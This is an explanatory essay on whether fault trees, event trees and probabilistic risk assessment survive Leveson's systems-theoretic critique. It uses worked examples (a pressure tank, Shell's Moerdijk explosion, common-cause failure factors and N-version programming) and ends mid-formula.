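# Defenses of fault trees, event trees and probabilistic risk assessment against the systems-theoretic critique

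## What are fault trees and event trees, and what do systems theorists say is wrong with them?

Engineers use fault trees, event trees and probabilistic risk assessment to work out how a complex system, such as a nuclear reactor or a spacecraft, could fail, and how often to expect it. An event tree is a diagram that runs forwards from a disturbance, through the success or failure of each safeguard, to the possible outcomes. A fault tree runs backwards from one unwanted event to the combinations of faults that produce it. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which some industries call quantitative risk assessment, combines the two and quantifies them. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) counts the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 as the first full-scope use of PRA.

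Since the early 2000s Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has argued that these methods rely on an outdated view of accidents as chains of component failures. Leveson and the researchers who share this view are systems theorists. They treat safety as a property of the whole system, including its people and management, that can't be found by inspecting parts one at a time. Practitioners reply that their trees can include the things Leveson says they miss, and often do. The argument began over chemical plants and aircraft and has since spread to AI, where *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) proposes using Leveson's method on the most capable models.

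### Three questions and a pressure tank

Analysts use a PRA to answer three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? In 1981, the risk analysts Kaplan and Garrick based a definition of risk on these questions. The National Academies' *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* writes it as R = {(Sᵢ, Lᵢ, Xᵢ)}, a list of scenarios S, each with its likelihood L and consequence X.

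Analysts start by defining the end states they want to avoid, according to *How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?* (Apostolakis, 2003). They then list the initiating events, which are disturbances that could lead to those states. They draw trees to find the sequences of events that connect the two, estimate probabilities from past experience and expert judgment, and rank the scenarios by expected frequency. The 1975 study estimated that severe damage to a reactor core would occur once in every 10,000 to 100,000 reactor-years, far more often than nuclear engineers had supposed.

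For example, suppose a pressurized tank has two relief valves, a primary and a backup, which vent through one shared pipe. When the pressure climbs too high, an operator opens the primary valve. If that valve stays shut, the operator opens the backup. The pressure climbs too high once in ten years.

That rise in pressure is the initiating event. The analyst then follows each sequence according to whether a system performs its function, until the sequence ends in safety or damage, as in the NRC's *Event tree* entry. The tank has one safeguard, the relief system, so its tree has two branches: the relief system works and the tank vents, or it fails and the tank bursts. A reactor has many safeguards, so its tree has many more branches.

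The analyst still needs the probability that the relief system does not work, and a fault tree supplies it. The standard manual is the NRC's own, by Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981), *Fault Tree Handbook*. Starting from the unwanted "top event", here "no relief", the analyst works down through gates. Under an AND gate, all the lower events must occur for the upper one to occur; under an OR gate, one is enough. The lower events are faults, a wider class than failures, and the analyst stops at basic events that need no further breakdown. The tank has three:

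- A: the primary valve stays shut.
- B: the backup valve stays shut.
- C: something blocks the shared pipe.

Gas has two ways out, and each closes if its own valve stays shut or the pipe has a blockage. For no relief, both must close:

no relief = (A or C) and (B or C)

Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and" and "or", reduces this to:

no relief = C or (A and B)

The two terms on the right are the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events that are enough to cause the top event. Even without numbers, they show that a blocked pipe alone makes the system fail, whereas both valves must stick to have the same effect.

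For numbers the analyst needs a rule for each gate. If the events are independent, so that one makes the other neither more nor less likely, the rules are:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

P(A or B) = 1 − (1 − P(A)) × (1 − P(B)), which is close to P(A) + P(B) when both are small

If each valve sticks on one demand in 100 and the pipe is blocked on one in 10,000, the pair of valves contributes 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 and the pipe contributes another 0.0001, so relief fails on about one demand in 5,000. With one demand every ten years, the tank bursts about once in 50,000 years.

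Much of that reassurance depends on assuming that the valves fail independently. The general rule for an AND gate is P(A) × P(B given A). If whatever jams the first valve always jams the second, P(B given A) is 1, the chance of no relief rises to about 0.0101, and the expected interval between bursts falls to roughly 1,000 years. Vesely and colleagues themselves warn that when failures depend on one another, the true values may be much higher than the calculated ones, which are then useful for comparing designs but not as absolute predictions.

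### STAMP and STPA

*A new accident model for engineering safer systems* (Leveson, 2004) introduced STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which starts from control instead of failure. Its basic element is a constraint on behavior, such as "the pressure in the tank must never exceed its limit". Losses occur when the controls over a system do not enforce its constraints. A component failure can cause this, but so can a flawed design, a bad instruction or a harmful interaction between parts that all work.

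The model is based on a feedback loop in which a controller, human or automatic, issues control actions to a process and receives feedback from it. The controller chooses its actions using a process model, which for an operator is a set of beliefs about the state of the plant and for a computer may be a few stored variables. If the process model is wrong, a controller that is working properly can still issue a disastrous command.

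Leveson's standard example is the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. The landing legs produced spurious signals as they unfolded, which was normal and expected. The onboard software took the signals for a touchdown, as its requirements specified, and shut off the descent engines while the craft was still in the air. In *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2024) traces a lander crash of this kind around the control loop, from false feedback to a wrong process model to the command to disable the thrusters.

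System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the hazard analysis method that Leveson built on the model. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) lists its four steps in order, and they apply to the tank as follows.

1. Define the purpose of the analysis. The loss to prevent is injury to people nearby, and the hazard is pressure above the tank's limit.
2. Model the control structure. The operator commands two valves, the valves act on the pressure, and gauges and indicator lights report back. Above the operator stand the managers who write the procedures and set the maintenance budget.
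3. Identify unsafe control actions. One is that the operator does not open the backup valve when the pressure is high and the primary valve is shut.
4. Identify loss scenarios, meaning the reasons why that might happen. The backup valve's controls may be broken. Or the operator may believe that the primary valve is open, and then the analyst has to ask where that belief came from.

A systems-theoretic analysis produces a set of scenarios for designers to eliminate, not a probability. In Leveson's *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), risk depends on how well the controls can enforce the constraints, not on the probability and severity of failures.

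### The charges

The 2004 paper states the critique in full for the first time. Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, extends it by attacking PRA directly, and the 2026 article restates it for the process industries. The three works differ in emphasis, but between them they contain six charges.

1. The trees contain only failures. In a batch reactor in England, programmers had instructions that on any fault the computer should sound an alarm and leave every control as it was. A signal of low oil in a gearbox arrived just after catalyst had entered the reactor, when the flow of cooling water had only begun to rise. The computer held the flow at that low level, and the reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air. Every component had met its specification. Leveson makes the same point about the 2014 explosion at Shell's plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, where a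 protection system closed an outlet to keep liquid out of the flare and so trapped the gas that was raising the pressure.

2. Analysts assume independence. At the Bhopal pesticide plant in 1984 the vent scrubber, flare tower, water spouts, refrigeration unit and various instruments were all out of operation together. Leveson argues that a PRA would most likely have treated these as separate failures and dismissed their coincidence as too remote to consider, although cost-cutting and poor management lay behind them.

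3. People appear as unreliable parts. Analysts count a human error as any departure from a prescribed sequence of actions, much as they would count a pump that stops. But operators depart from written procedures constantly, often for good reasons, and at Three Mile Island one of their major mistakes was to follow the procedures they had. The 2026 version adds that operators now mostly supervise automation, and that they go wrong because they are confused about what state the system is in, not at random.

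4. Management and culture drop out. Event-based models are "poor at representing systemic accident factors", as Leveson put it in 2004. The book describes what happens when analysts try to include them anyway: they have no sound way to obtain a probability, so they omit the factor or "a number is pulled out of the air for convenience". An attempt in the 1970s to put management into a fault tree, the Management Oversight Risk Tree, ended in Leveson's view as a general checklist.

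5. The methods cannot cope with software and design errors. Software does not wear out; it does what its developers intended, in a situation where that is dangerous. Hence Leveson's scorn in 2004 for fault trees with "useless (and misleading) boxes" labeled "Software Fails". The same paper judges that extending PRA to software, management and complex human work "leads to a dead end". Twenty-two years later the verdict is that no attempt to extend the traditional techniques to factors like software has succeeded in practice.

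6. Causation becomes a straight line. The links in an event chain are nearly always direct, which makes feedback hard to include, and the choice of a first event is arbitrary. Gradual change is harder still. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized with its bow doors open, killing 193 people, after separate groups had made decisions about the ship, the harbor, the cargo and the timetable without seeing how these would combine. Leveson concludes that "Traditional event-chain models cannot describe this process adequately."

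### Four tests for a defense

Some of these charges concern what a tree can represent, as when the book describes causal factors "that cannot be included in an event chain". Others concern what analysts usually do. According to the same chapter, design errors "are usually omitted". A practitioner who draws a fault tree with a design error in it answers the first charge but not the second, because one example doesn't show that analysts usually include such errors.

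A defense of these methods therefore has to show that they can express the cause, that they lead analysts to find it, that analysts can quantify it from evidence rather than guesswork, and that analysts do all this in ordinary practice, not only in showpiece studies.

Defenders of PRA acknowledge that it has limits. Apostolakis, who argues that PRA has made nuclear power safer, listed in 2003 what assessments handled badly or not at all: human errors during an accident (especially errors of commission, which are actions that make matters worse), digital software failures, safety culture, and design and manufacturing errors. Much of that list also appears in Leveson's. Apostolakis answers that PRA supplements traditional safety requirements, such as testing and redundancy, and that nobody should base a decision on its results alone.

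An accident that Leveson recounts shows the gap between the first two tests. It involved an Air Force system with a primary and a backup relief valve, like the tank above. An operator commanded the primary valve to open. Both the position indicator and the "open" light came on, so the operator did not open the backup. But the primary valve was shut, and the system exploded. Investigators found that the indicator circuit detected only whether power had reached the valve, not whether the valve had moved. An extensive PRA had correctly given a low probability to both valves failing together, but it did not cover the wiring.

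Drawing this cause takes one more basic event. Let D stand for "the light comes on although the primary valve is shut, and the operator leaves the backup alone". The backup route is now closed if B, C or D occurs, and the algebra gives:

no relief = C or (A and B) or (A and D)

If the light is wired this way and the operator always trusts it, D occurs whenever A does. One stuck valve is then enough to cause a burst. With the invented figures for the tank, the interval between bursts drops from 50,000 years to about 1,000, the same as if the two valves always jammed together.

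The method easily passes the first test but fails the second, because nothing in the rules for gates and cut sets would have led an analyst to include D. An analyst had to think of it, and Vesely and colleagues say that the faults in a tree "cover only the most credible faults as assessed by the analyst". The case does not prove that STPA would have done better, since Leveson describes it with the investigators' findings in hand, though STPA's fourth step does direct attention to what the operator believes and why. On the third test, Leveson argues that nobody could have quantified the probability of that wiring error, and that anyone who had found it should have rewired the light.

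## Do fault trees see only component failures?

The *Fault Tree Handbook* of 1981 answered the charge that fault trees contain only failures more than twenty years before Leveson set it out. In it, Vesely and colleagues allow a tree to contain hardware failures, human errors "or any other pertinent events" that can bring about the top event. They also distinguish a "fault" from a "failure", using examples in which the equipment worked.

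### Faults that are not failures

Vesely and colleagues distinguish faults from failures. A relay is a switch that closes when a voltage is applied to it. If it stays open when the voltage is applied, it has failed. If it closes at the wrong moment because something upstream malfunctioned, the relay has not failed, but the circuit may now be in a dangerous state. They call this a fault. In their next example, one leaf of a drawbridge suddenly rises a few feet because the attendant gave the command at the wrong time. The bridge did not fail, since it responded correctly to the command, but the attendant counts as part of the system.

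The last example comes from an early battle of the American Civil War. General Beauregard sent an officer a message by mounted messenger, then two successive amendments by separate riders. All three riders delivered their messages, but out of order, which hurt the conduct of the battle. This is about as pure a case of harmful interaction between working parts as Leveson's own examples.

So failures are only one kind of fault. An analyst who follows the handbook writes in each box of the tree what the undesired state is and when it occurs, because a closed relay may be harmless at one moment and dangerous at the next.

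The handbook also divides the faults of a component into three kinds:

- A primary fault happens under conditions the component was built for. A tank bursts below its rated pressure because of a defective weld.
- A secondary fault happens under conditions it was not built for. The tank bursts because the pressure went above the rating.
- A command fault is correct operation at the wrong time or in the wrong place. An arming device in a warhead closes too soon because of a stray signal from upstream.

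These categories are part of the procedure. At each box, the analyst asks whether the fault could consist of a component failure. If not, the analyst treats it as a state of the whole system and looks for the immediate causes that are together just enough to produce it. If so, the analyst draws an OR gate underneath and looks for primary, secondary and command causes. The analyst therefore considers, for every component in the tree, whether it could have worked properly but at the wrong moment.

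The handbook's "No Miracles" rule also matters for safety devices that do harm. If a component would carry a dangerous sequence forward by working normally, the analyst has to assume that it works normally and cannot count on a chance failure to stop the sequence.

Fault trees can therefore contain more than component failures, but Leveson's criticism is stronger when applied to where trees tend to end. Vesely and colleagues tell the analyst to keep working downwards to a limit that "consists of basic component failures of one sort or another". If the aim is to calculate a probability, the analyst should stop at component failures for which data are obtainable. An analyst who follows this advice will usually trace a command fault further down, to the broken part or mistaken person that sent the wrong signal. If everything upstream also worked, as with Beauregard's riders, the advice gives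 no obvious place to stop. Vesely and colleagues also do not promise that a tree will be complete.

### Equipment that runs but does not do its job

Twenty years later Bill Vesely, the handbook's first author, defended a similar position. In *From Our Readers*, a letter to the *Journal of System Safety*, Vesely, Fragola and Stamatelatos (2002) replied to Jack Crawford's article of the previous year, *What's Wrong with the Numbers?* Crawford had spent 17 years assessing the safety of weapon systems in Britain and Australia.

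Crawford argued that PRA encourages analysts to assume that systems fail only when their critical components do, and so to neglect accidents in which everything works as designed. One of the article's examples is a collision at an unstaffed railway crossing where neither driver did anything wrong and no equipment failed. Another is a proposed antitank mine that, in certain conditions, would have killed soldiers who followed the correct drill for laying it. The first Ariane 5 rocket had an estimated 98.5% chance of success before launch, but it exploded after 40 seconds, although its software worked as designed.

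Crawford also doubted that random breakdowns cause many accidents. A booklet from Britain's Health and Safety Executive described 34 failures of control systems, and its summary of causes attributed none of them to random hardware failure. At a Ministry of Defence meeting, a dozen specialists could think of only one accident caused by a combination of genuinely random events. Neither is a proper sample, and Crawford acknowledged that PRA may have helped make such accidents rare.

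Analysts can miss even plain component failures. Crawford describes an electromechanical device whose designers predicted about nine mechanical failures per billion operating hours. In a test of four devices, two failed before they had run for an hour in total. They failed in two different ways, and the analysts had considered neither.

In their reply, Vesely and colleagues distinguish a failure to operate, in which equipment does not run, from a failure to function, in which it runs but does not achieve its purpose. For example, an air conditioner may run without cooling the control room, a spray system may run without washing radioactive particles out of the air, and a booster rocket may fire with too little thrust to reach orbit. They write that PRA can model these functional failures and that many PRAs of nuclear plants do. Those studies cover the response times of safety systems and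 operators, pumps blocked by steam, pressure surges in water lines, and the forces on a valve that has to close against the flow during an accident.

This takes more work than adding a box to a tree. In the tank example, a relief valve either opened or stayed shut. Suppose instead that the valve opens fully but the gas builds up faster than the valve can release it. The analyst now needs the probability that the demand exceeds the capacity:

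P(valve too small) = P(flow of gas to be vented > flow the valve can pass)

Both flows vary with pressure and temperature, so the analyst has to model the physics, find out what performance the system requires, and gather test measurements of what the equipment delivers. The analyst then enters the result in the tree as the probability of one more event. Nuclear analysts have the physical models and test programs to do this. An industry without them could add the same event to its tree but would have little basis for estimating its probability.

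The reply also concedes a major point, that "most PRAs only model failure to operate." The three blame poor communication of assumptions, not the method, and maintain that a PRA of this narrower kind is still useful for a system that has already run and functioned, or for a copy of one. This defense is reasonable for a fleet of similar pumps but much weaker for a new design, where nobody yet knows whether the equipment will do its job when it runs, and where Leveson most wants hazard analysis to help.

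Vesely and colleagues also object that Crawford's comparisons of predicted and actual causes have no statistical basis, because a single accident cannot refute a probability. They are right about the numbers, since one lost rocket is compatible with a 98.5% chance of success. But Crawford was also asking whether the analysts had considered the cause, which anyone can check by reading the analysis. The two sides largely agree about ordinary practice on that question, though neither gives a count.

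Crawford also comes close to agreeing with Vesely and colleagues about assumptions. Crawford warns that analysts may leave an assumption unstated and that people then forget it, which leaves the system prone to an accident once circumstances make the assumption false. Vesely and colleagues answer that a PRA applies only within its assumptions, which analysts must state and someone must keep checking, as the NRC does at nuclear plants.

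### The Moerdijk explosion as a fault tree

The 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk plant is a good test case because Leveson chose it to illustrate what the traditional methods leave out. In the 2026 paper, she stresses that no physical control failed until the vessels gave way.

Shell was restarting a unit after replacing the catalyst pellets in its two reactors. To warm the reactors, the operators circulated heated ethylbenzene, a flammable liquid, through the pellets. In Leveson's list of events, an unforeseen reaction between the ethylbenzene and the catalyst then produced gas. The system that keeps liquid out of the flare, where the plant burns off waste gas, closed the gas outlet. The heating continued, more gas formed, and the pressure rose too fast for the relief devices. A reactor exploded, injuring two people and starting a large fire.

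Leveson describes the physical events in *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident*. (CAST is an accident investigation method that, like STPA, builds on STAMP.) The pellets had to stay wet so that the liquid could carry heat away, and a flow of nitrogen helped spread the liquid over them. On the night of the accident, there was too little nitrogen, and the ethylbenzene flow to the second reactor fell almost to zero twice in the last hour. Dry patches formed and grew very hot, and the reactor had too few temperature sensors to detect them. The relief valves were designed for pressure from the hydrogen supply, not for gas from a runaway reaction, which speeds up with its own heat.

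To draw the tree, the analyst starts from the top event, "the second reactor bursts". For that to happen, gas must form quickly and must not be able to leave quickly enough, which makes an AND gate. Gas forms quickly if the catalyst reacts, part of it is dry and the heating continues. It can't leave quickly enough if the outlet is closed and the relief devices are too small. There are six events at the bottom:

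- R: the catalyst reacts with warm ethylbenzene.
- N: there is too little nitrogen to spread the liquid.
- E: the flow of ethylbenzene falters.
- H: the operators continue heating.
- L: the level protection closes the gas outlet.
- V: the relief devices are too small for the rate at which gas forms.

Either N or E is enough to leave dry patches, so:

burst = R and (N or E) and H and L and V

There are two minimal cut sets, one with N and one with E. At Moerdijk all six events occurred.

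The handbook's method can represent each of them. L is a command fault, since the protection system worked properly but did so when the reactor needed to vent. The signal was also correct, because the liquid level was too high. Under the No Miracles rule, the analyst has to assume that the outlet will close. V is a functional failure in the sense of the 2002 letter, and the reactor's rupture is a secondary fault, like that of the tank exposed to a pressure above its rating. R is a fact about chemistry and not a fault in any component, but the notation can include such conditions. Vesely and colleagues illustrate one of their gates with a chemical reaction that goes to completion only when a catalyst is present.

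An earlier incident fits the same tree. *Explosies MSPO2 Shell Moerdijk* (2015), the official account of the explosion by the Dutch Safety Board (Onderzoeksraad voor Veiligheid), describes a runaway in April 2010 at a similar Shell plant in Nanhai, China, where the temperature in the reactors passed 685°C without an explosion. One difference from Moerdijk was that the gas outlet to the flare opened in time, so L was missing. The central pump also broke down and cut off the supply of ethylbenzene, a lucky failure of the kind that the No Miracles rule forbids an analyst to rely on.

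A fault tree can therefore represent the accident, including the protective devices. It is harder to say whether anyone would have drawn this tree in 2013.

### What everyone at Moerdijk believed

R appears in both cut sets, so the probability of a burst is at most the probability of R. An analyst who is certain that the catalyst can't react sets P(R) to zero, and this route to an explosion then has zero probability in the assessment, however likely the other five events are. Leveson reports that everyone involved believed the catalyst couldn't react, and so concluded that a runaway was impossible.

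Shell once had evidence for this belief. In 1977, according to the Onderzoeksraad voor Veiligheid, it heated ethylbenzene to 130°C with the catalyst then in use and found no reaction. Around 2000 it compared new catalysts, but it ran those tests without ethylbenzene and did not consider start-up conditions. In 2011 the maker of the chosen catalyst changed its production process, and the content of chromium(VI) compounds, which include the substance that first reacted, rose from 0.1–0.2 percent by weight to as much as 5 percent. The maker listed the new composition on the safety data sheet, but Shell did not notice. When Shell screened the risks of the new version in 2014, it assumed that the properties had stayed the same.

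Allowing even a small chance that the catalyst reacts would have changed the calculation. Suppose, with invented figures, that an analyst had put that chance at 1 in 100, and the chance of all the other conditions, given a reaction, at 1 in 10. The result would be one explosion per 1,000 restarts, far too many to ignore. The catalyst either reacts or doesn't, so the 1 in 100 would measure the analyst's uncertainty, not how often something happens. Testing the catalyst would have been better than estimating the chance, because the Dutch investigators concluded that a basic laboratory test would have revealed the reaction.

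Nobody at Shell seems to have come close to choosing such a number. The company ran dozens of quantitative risk analyses for the plant but left this unit out because it was smaller than others and ranked as less dangerous. For the plant's safety report, Shell did consider an ethylbenzene explosion elsewhere, after a leak and a spark. It rated the effects as very large but the chance as very small, and used more likely accidents for the detailed scenarios. The investigators write that such an explosion in this unit was literally unimaginable to Shell. The accident is therefore poor evidence of what a carefully drawn tree would have missed. It is much better evidence that a company can rely on a false belief when deciding what to analyze, and so leave out the analysis that would have corrected it.

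If an analyst had drawn a fault tree, working down one step at a time from "gas forms faster than it can leave", they would have had to ask where gas could come from, and a reaction inside the reactor is an obvious candidate. But the 1977 test seemed to have answered that already. The designers had also considered a runaway and, as Leveson recounts, estimated that it would reach about 74°C and a few bar of pressure, too little to open a relief valve. Experience did not shake the company's confidence either. A reaction with hydrogen took a Moerdijk reactor to about 200°C in 1999, and after the Nanhai runaway Shell blamed a hydrogen leak, although the operators there suspected the ethylbenzene. According to the handbook, a tree can succeed only if the analyst has a "clear and complete understanding of the system", and here the understanding was wrong.

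STPA would have had the same problem. An analyst at Moerdijk listing unsafe control actions could have written that heating too fast is unsafe because it may damage the pellets, which people there already knew. But the analyst would have had to suspect that the catalyst could react before writing that heating is unsafe because it may be reacting. Searching for operators' false beliefs would not have helped either, because an analyst who shares a belief has no reason to call it false. Leveson herself names the incorrect mental model of the plant's hazard analysts as an important cause of the accident, and changing their method would not by itself have changed what they thought about ethylbenzene.

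STPA had a better chance of finding the flaw in the gas outlet. Closing the outlet is unsafe whenever pressure is building up in the reactor, and an analyst can see that without knowing any chemistry. Leveson remarks that the conflict between keeping liquid out of the flare and letting gas into it "seems like a predictable design flaw". Since L is in both cut sets, a design that removed it would have eliminated both. But a fault tree analyst who takes excess pressure as the top event, and looks for command faults as the handbook instructs, should also identify the outlet valve. Only blind trials can show whether people using either method actually find such flaws, because anyone reconstructing this accident already knows its cause.

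On the belief itself, Leveson's remedy resembles the one in the 2002 letter. The analysts record what the design's safety depends on, and someone watches for changes. At Moerdijk, that would have meant a check whenever the composition of the catalyst changed. Shell already had a procedure for assessing the risks of changes, but the Onderzoeksraad voor Veiligheid found that Shell did not apply it consistently. The plant's own management review for 2013 still gave the procedure a green score.

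Shell's principal technical safety engineer, Marion den Hollander, later explained to fellow engineers why testing had not caught the problem either. *Boom what happened*, from the Dutch engineers' institute KIVI, reports that Shell had a program of experiments on runaway hazards but never tested this reaction because it considered the liquid inert to the catalyst. One lesson den Hollander drew was that design teams must let outsiders help review the experiments they plan.

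## Can they represent failures that share a cause?

Leveson uses Bhopal, where several safety systems were out of operation at once, to illustrate the charge that analysts assume failures are independent. But when PRA analysts know of a shared cause, they draw it in the tree. For shared causes they can't name, they add an allowance estimated from records of equipment that failed together.

### Drawing the cause in the tree

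The pressure tank already has one shared cause, the blocked pipe (event C), which sits under both valves. Other shared causes work the same way. Suppose one technician services both valves on the same day, and let M stand for "the technician leaves both valves disconnected from their controls". The analyst places M under each valve:

no relief = (A or C or M) and (B or C or M)

This reduces to:

no relief = C or M or (A and B)

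One mistake by one person is now enough to defeat both valves. Anyone who reads the cut sets can see this without any numbers, and can also see a remedy, which is to have different people service the two valves.

An analyst could treat Bhopal in the same way. With invented figures, if each of four safety systems there is out of operation a tenth of the time, independently of the others, all four are out together 1 time in 10,000. If the analyst then adds one event under all four, "the owner has stopped paying for upkeep", and gives it a chance of 1 in 50, the chance that all four are out rises to about 1 in 50, some 200 times higher. The tree can easily express the shared cause, but the 1 in 50 is much harder to defend, since the analyst would be judging a company's conduct rather than counting breakdowns.

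Nuclear engineers still argue about which shared causes belong in the fault tree. In *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method*, Wishart, Kiper and Beckton (2026) examine failures from extreme environmental stress, such as debris clogging a plant's water intake. In American records for 2006 to 2020, these failures were about ten times as likely as the average failure to disable both components in a pair. Analysts have treated them as random breakdowns that might follow any disturbance. Wishart and colleagues, who work for an industry research institute and a reactor manufacturer, want analysts to model the debris as the disturbance and the pump failures as its consequence.

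Drawing a cause explicitly has the weakness that the Air Force accident exposed: somebody has to think of it first.

### Beta factors and alpha factors

When several components fail from a shared cause, engineers call it a common-cause failure. The simplest way to model it is with the beta factor, β, the fraction of a component's failures that also disable its redundant partners.

Take two identical valves, each of which fails on demand with probability Q. The analyst splits Q into two parts. A share βQ comes from causes that disable both valves, and the remaining (1 − β)Q comes from causes that affect one valve alone. Both valves fail if the shared cause strikes, with probability βQ, or if each fails for its own reasons, with probability (1 − β)Q × (1 − β)Q. Ignoring the tiny overlap between the two:

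P(both fail) = (1 − β)²Q² + βQ

With Q = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the first term is 0.000081 and the second is 0.001, so the total is about 0.00108. Assuming independence would have given 0.0001. Nearly all of that total comes from the shared causes, although they account for only a tenth of each valve's failures. With the blocked pipe included as before, the tank bursts about once in 8,500 years, compared with once in 50,000 years if the failures were independent.

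The formula also changes which improvements are worth buying. Valves that stick a tenth as often would cut the estimate a hundredfold if failures were independent, but they cut this formula's estimate only about tenfold. Adding a third valve of the same kind barely helps, because in this model a shared cause disables every valve in the group, so the chance of losing all three is still about 0.001.

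That assumption is often too harsh, since a shared cause may disable two pumps out of three and leave the last one running. The alpha-factor model allows for this. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, give the definition for a group of m redundant components, where nₖ is the number of recorded events in which exactly k of them failed:

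αₖ = nₖ / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ)

Suppose the records for groups of three pumps contain 100 failure events. One pump failed in 95 of the events, two pumps failed in 4, and all three failed in 1. Then α₁ is 0.95, α₂ is 0.04 and α₃ is 0.01. An analyst can use these values to give different probabilities to losing two pumps and losing three, which matters if the plant needs only one.

Analysts can also calculate a separate factor for each kind of cause. For pairs of motor-driven pumps, Ma and colleagues put α₂ at about 0.011 over all causes, but at 0.035 for failures due to the pump's environment and 0.019 for those due to human error. So if heat or flooding has disabled one pump, the other is more likely than usual to fail too. The NRC wanted these figures for assessing real incidents, in which investigators usually know why the first component failed.

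Unlike an explicit event, these allowances cover causes that the analyst never thought of, provided that similar causes have disabled similar equipment before. The result on the second test, finding the cause, is mixed. The estimate accounts for such a cause without identifying it, so nobody can remove it.

### Where the numbers come from

Crawford, in the 2001 article on PRA, called beta factors arbitrary "fudge factors" and no substitute for understanding how the parts of a system depend on each other. Vesely and colleagues replied that analysts estimate the factors from the NRC's databases of actual joint failures, and that when these failures matter, analysts then look for specific causes and protections.

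The reply is largely right for American nuclear plants. Idaho National Laboratory maintains the database and, with the NRC, updates the factors every five years. But there are fewer and fewer new events to estimate from. Ma and colleagues count 164 common-cause failures in the five years from 1997 to 2001 and only 13 in the four years from 2017 to 2020. Complete failures, in which the whole group failed, fell from 25 to 2. The decline is good for safety, but Ma and colleagues warn that estimation will become more and more difficult and may need a new method.

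Analysts begin with a prior, an estimate drawn from a broad class of equipment, and adjust it as records come in for the equipment at hand. When there are few records, the final figure stays close to the prior. Until recently, the prior combined all types of component. When the laboratory separated them, the typical shared fraction for strainers, which keep debris out of the water, was two to three times higher than the general figure, and the fraction for pumps and generators was 40 to 70 percent lower. An analyst who borrows a factor from dissimilar equipment could easily make an error of that size.

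Splitting the data by cause makes the shortage worse. About a quarter of the cause-specific entries that Wishart and colleagues reviewed have an error factor above 20, meaning the top of the plausible range is more than 20 times the middle value. One entry in twenty has an error factor above 10,000. They recommend dropping any entry with an error factor above 20 and asking experts instead, which brings back some of the arbitrariness Crawford complained about.

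The database also oversimplifies causes, because coders may enter only one per event and usually enter the most immediate. Wishart and colleagues repeat an example from the NRC's guidance in which a pump fails because of high humidity. The humidity came from a steam leak and reached the pump's controls because maintenance staff had not sealed the cabinet properly. The database would normally list only "humidity". That is enough to calculate how often pumps fail together, but it gives little help in preventing those failures. Leveson similarly complains that analysts stop at the nearest event. The coding can also be inconsistent. For one event, the joint record lists construction or installation as the cause, while the records of the two individual failures list an inadequate procedure.

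Even a perfect record of past failures would omit causes that have not yet occurred. At Moerdijk, no count of past valve and pump failures would have included a reaction between the catalyst and ethylbenzene. The record would also contain no data on a design that has not yet run, so the analyst has to assume that the new equipment will behave like older equipment.

The second gap is appearing with digital control systems, even in an industry with unusually good records. In fiscal year 2024 the NRC asked the laboratory to explore whether operating experience could provide common-cause factors for these systems, and in July 2026 that study was still unfinished. Ma and colleagues already distinguish two problems. If one control system runs many pumps, its failure can stop all of them, and the analyst should draw that dependence in the tree. If redundant control channels run software that does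 the same job, the software may fail in every channel at once, so the analyst needs a probability of joint failure.

### Programs that fail together

One proposed defense against such failures is N-version programming, in which N teams separately write programs from the same specification. The system runs all N programs on the same inputs and uses the majority answer. If the programs fail independently, a few of ordinary reliability should make an extremely reliable system. Some advocates even suggested buying software by mail order from hobbyists. Interest has returned now that language models write programs cheaply, and The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with many implementations of one specification.

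Leveson co-wrote the best-known test of the independence assumption long before STAMP. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students each write a version of the same program, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss it with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, and each was given a different set so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

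Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, there would have been only about 126 joint failures. The test statistic was 100.51, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99 percent level.

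Some pairs were far worse than average. One Virginia program failed 323 times in the million runs, and one Irvine program failed on every one of those inputs. By chance, they should have had less than one failure in common. The Irvine program would have been useless as a backup for the Virginia program, even though it was right more than 99.9 percent of the time and its author worked on the other side of the country.

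Knight and Leveson traced some of the shared faults. The programs had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. One way is to measure the angle at one of the points, which is 0° if the other two lie on the same side and 180° if they lie on opposite sides. More than one programmer forgot the 180° case. Four programmers made another mistake by comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is harmless in exact arithmetic but can go wrong on a computer because of rounding. Knight and Leveson blame neither fault on the specification. In questionnaires, the programmers gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts of the problem they had found hard.

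The experiment was limited to one problem and programs of at most 1,004 lines. Most of the programmers had less than a year's experience outside their degrees, although the program by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with others. When supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had examined one aspect of the technique, the statistical independence of failures. Their original paper had already allowed that extra versions might still improve reliability, though by less than calculations that assume independence predict.

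Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had meanwhile worked out why separate teams are not enough. Let θ(x) be the fraction of programmers whose program would fail on input x, which is a measure of how difficult that input is. Choose two programmers at random. On that one input their programs fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². But a system in use meets many inputs, some harder than others, so the overall chance is the average of θ(x)² across them. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, and therefore:

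P(both fail) = μ² + σ²

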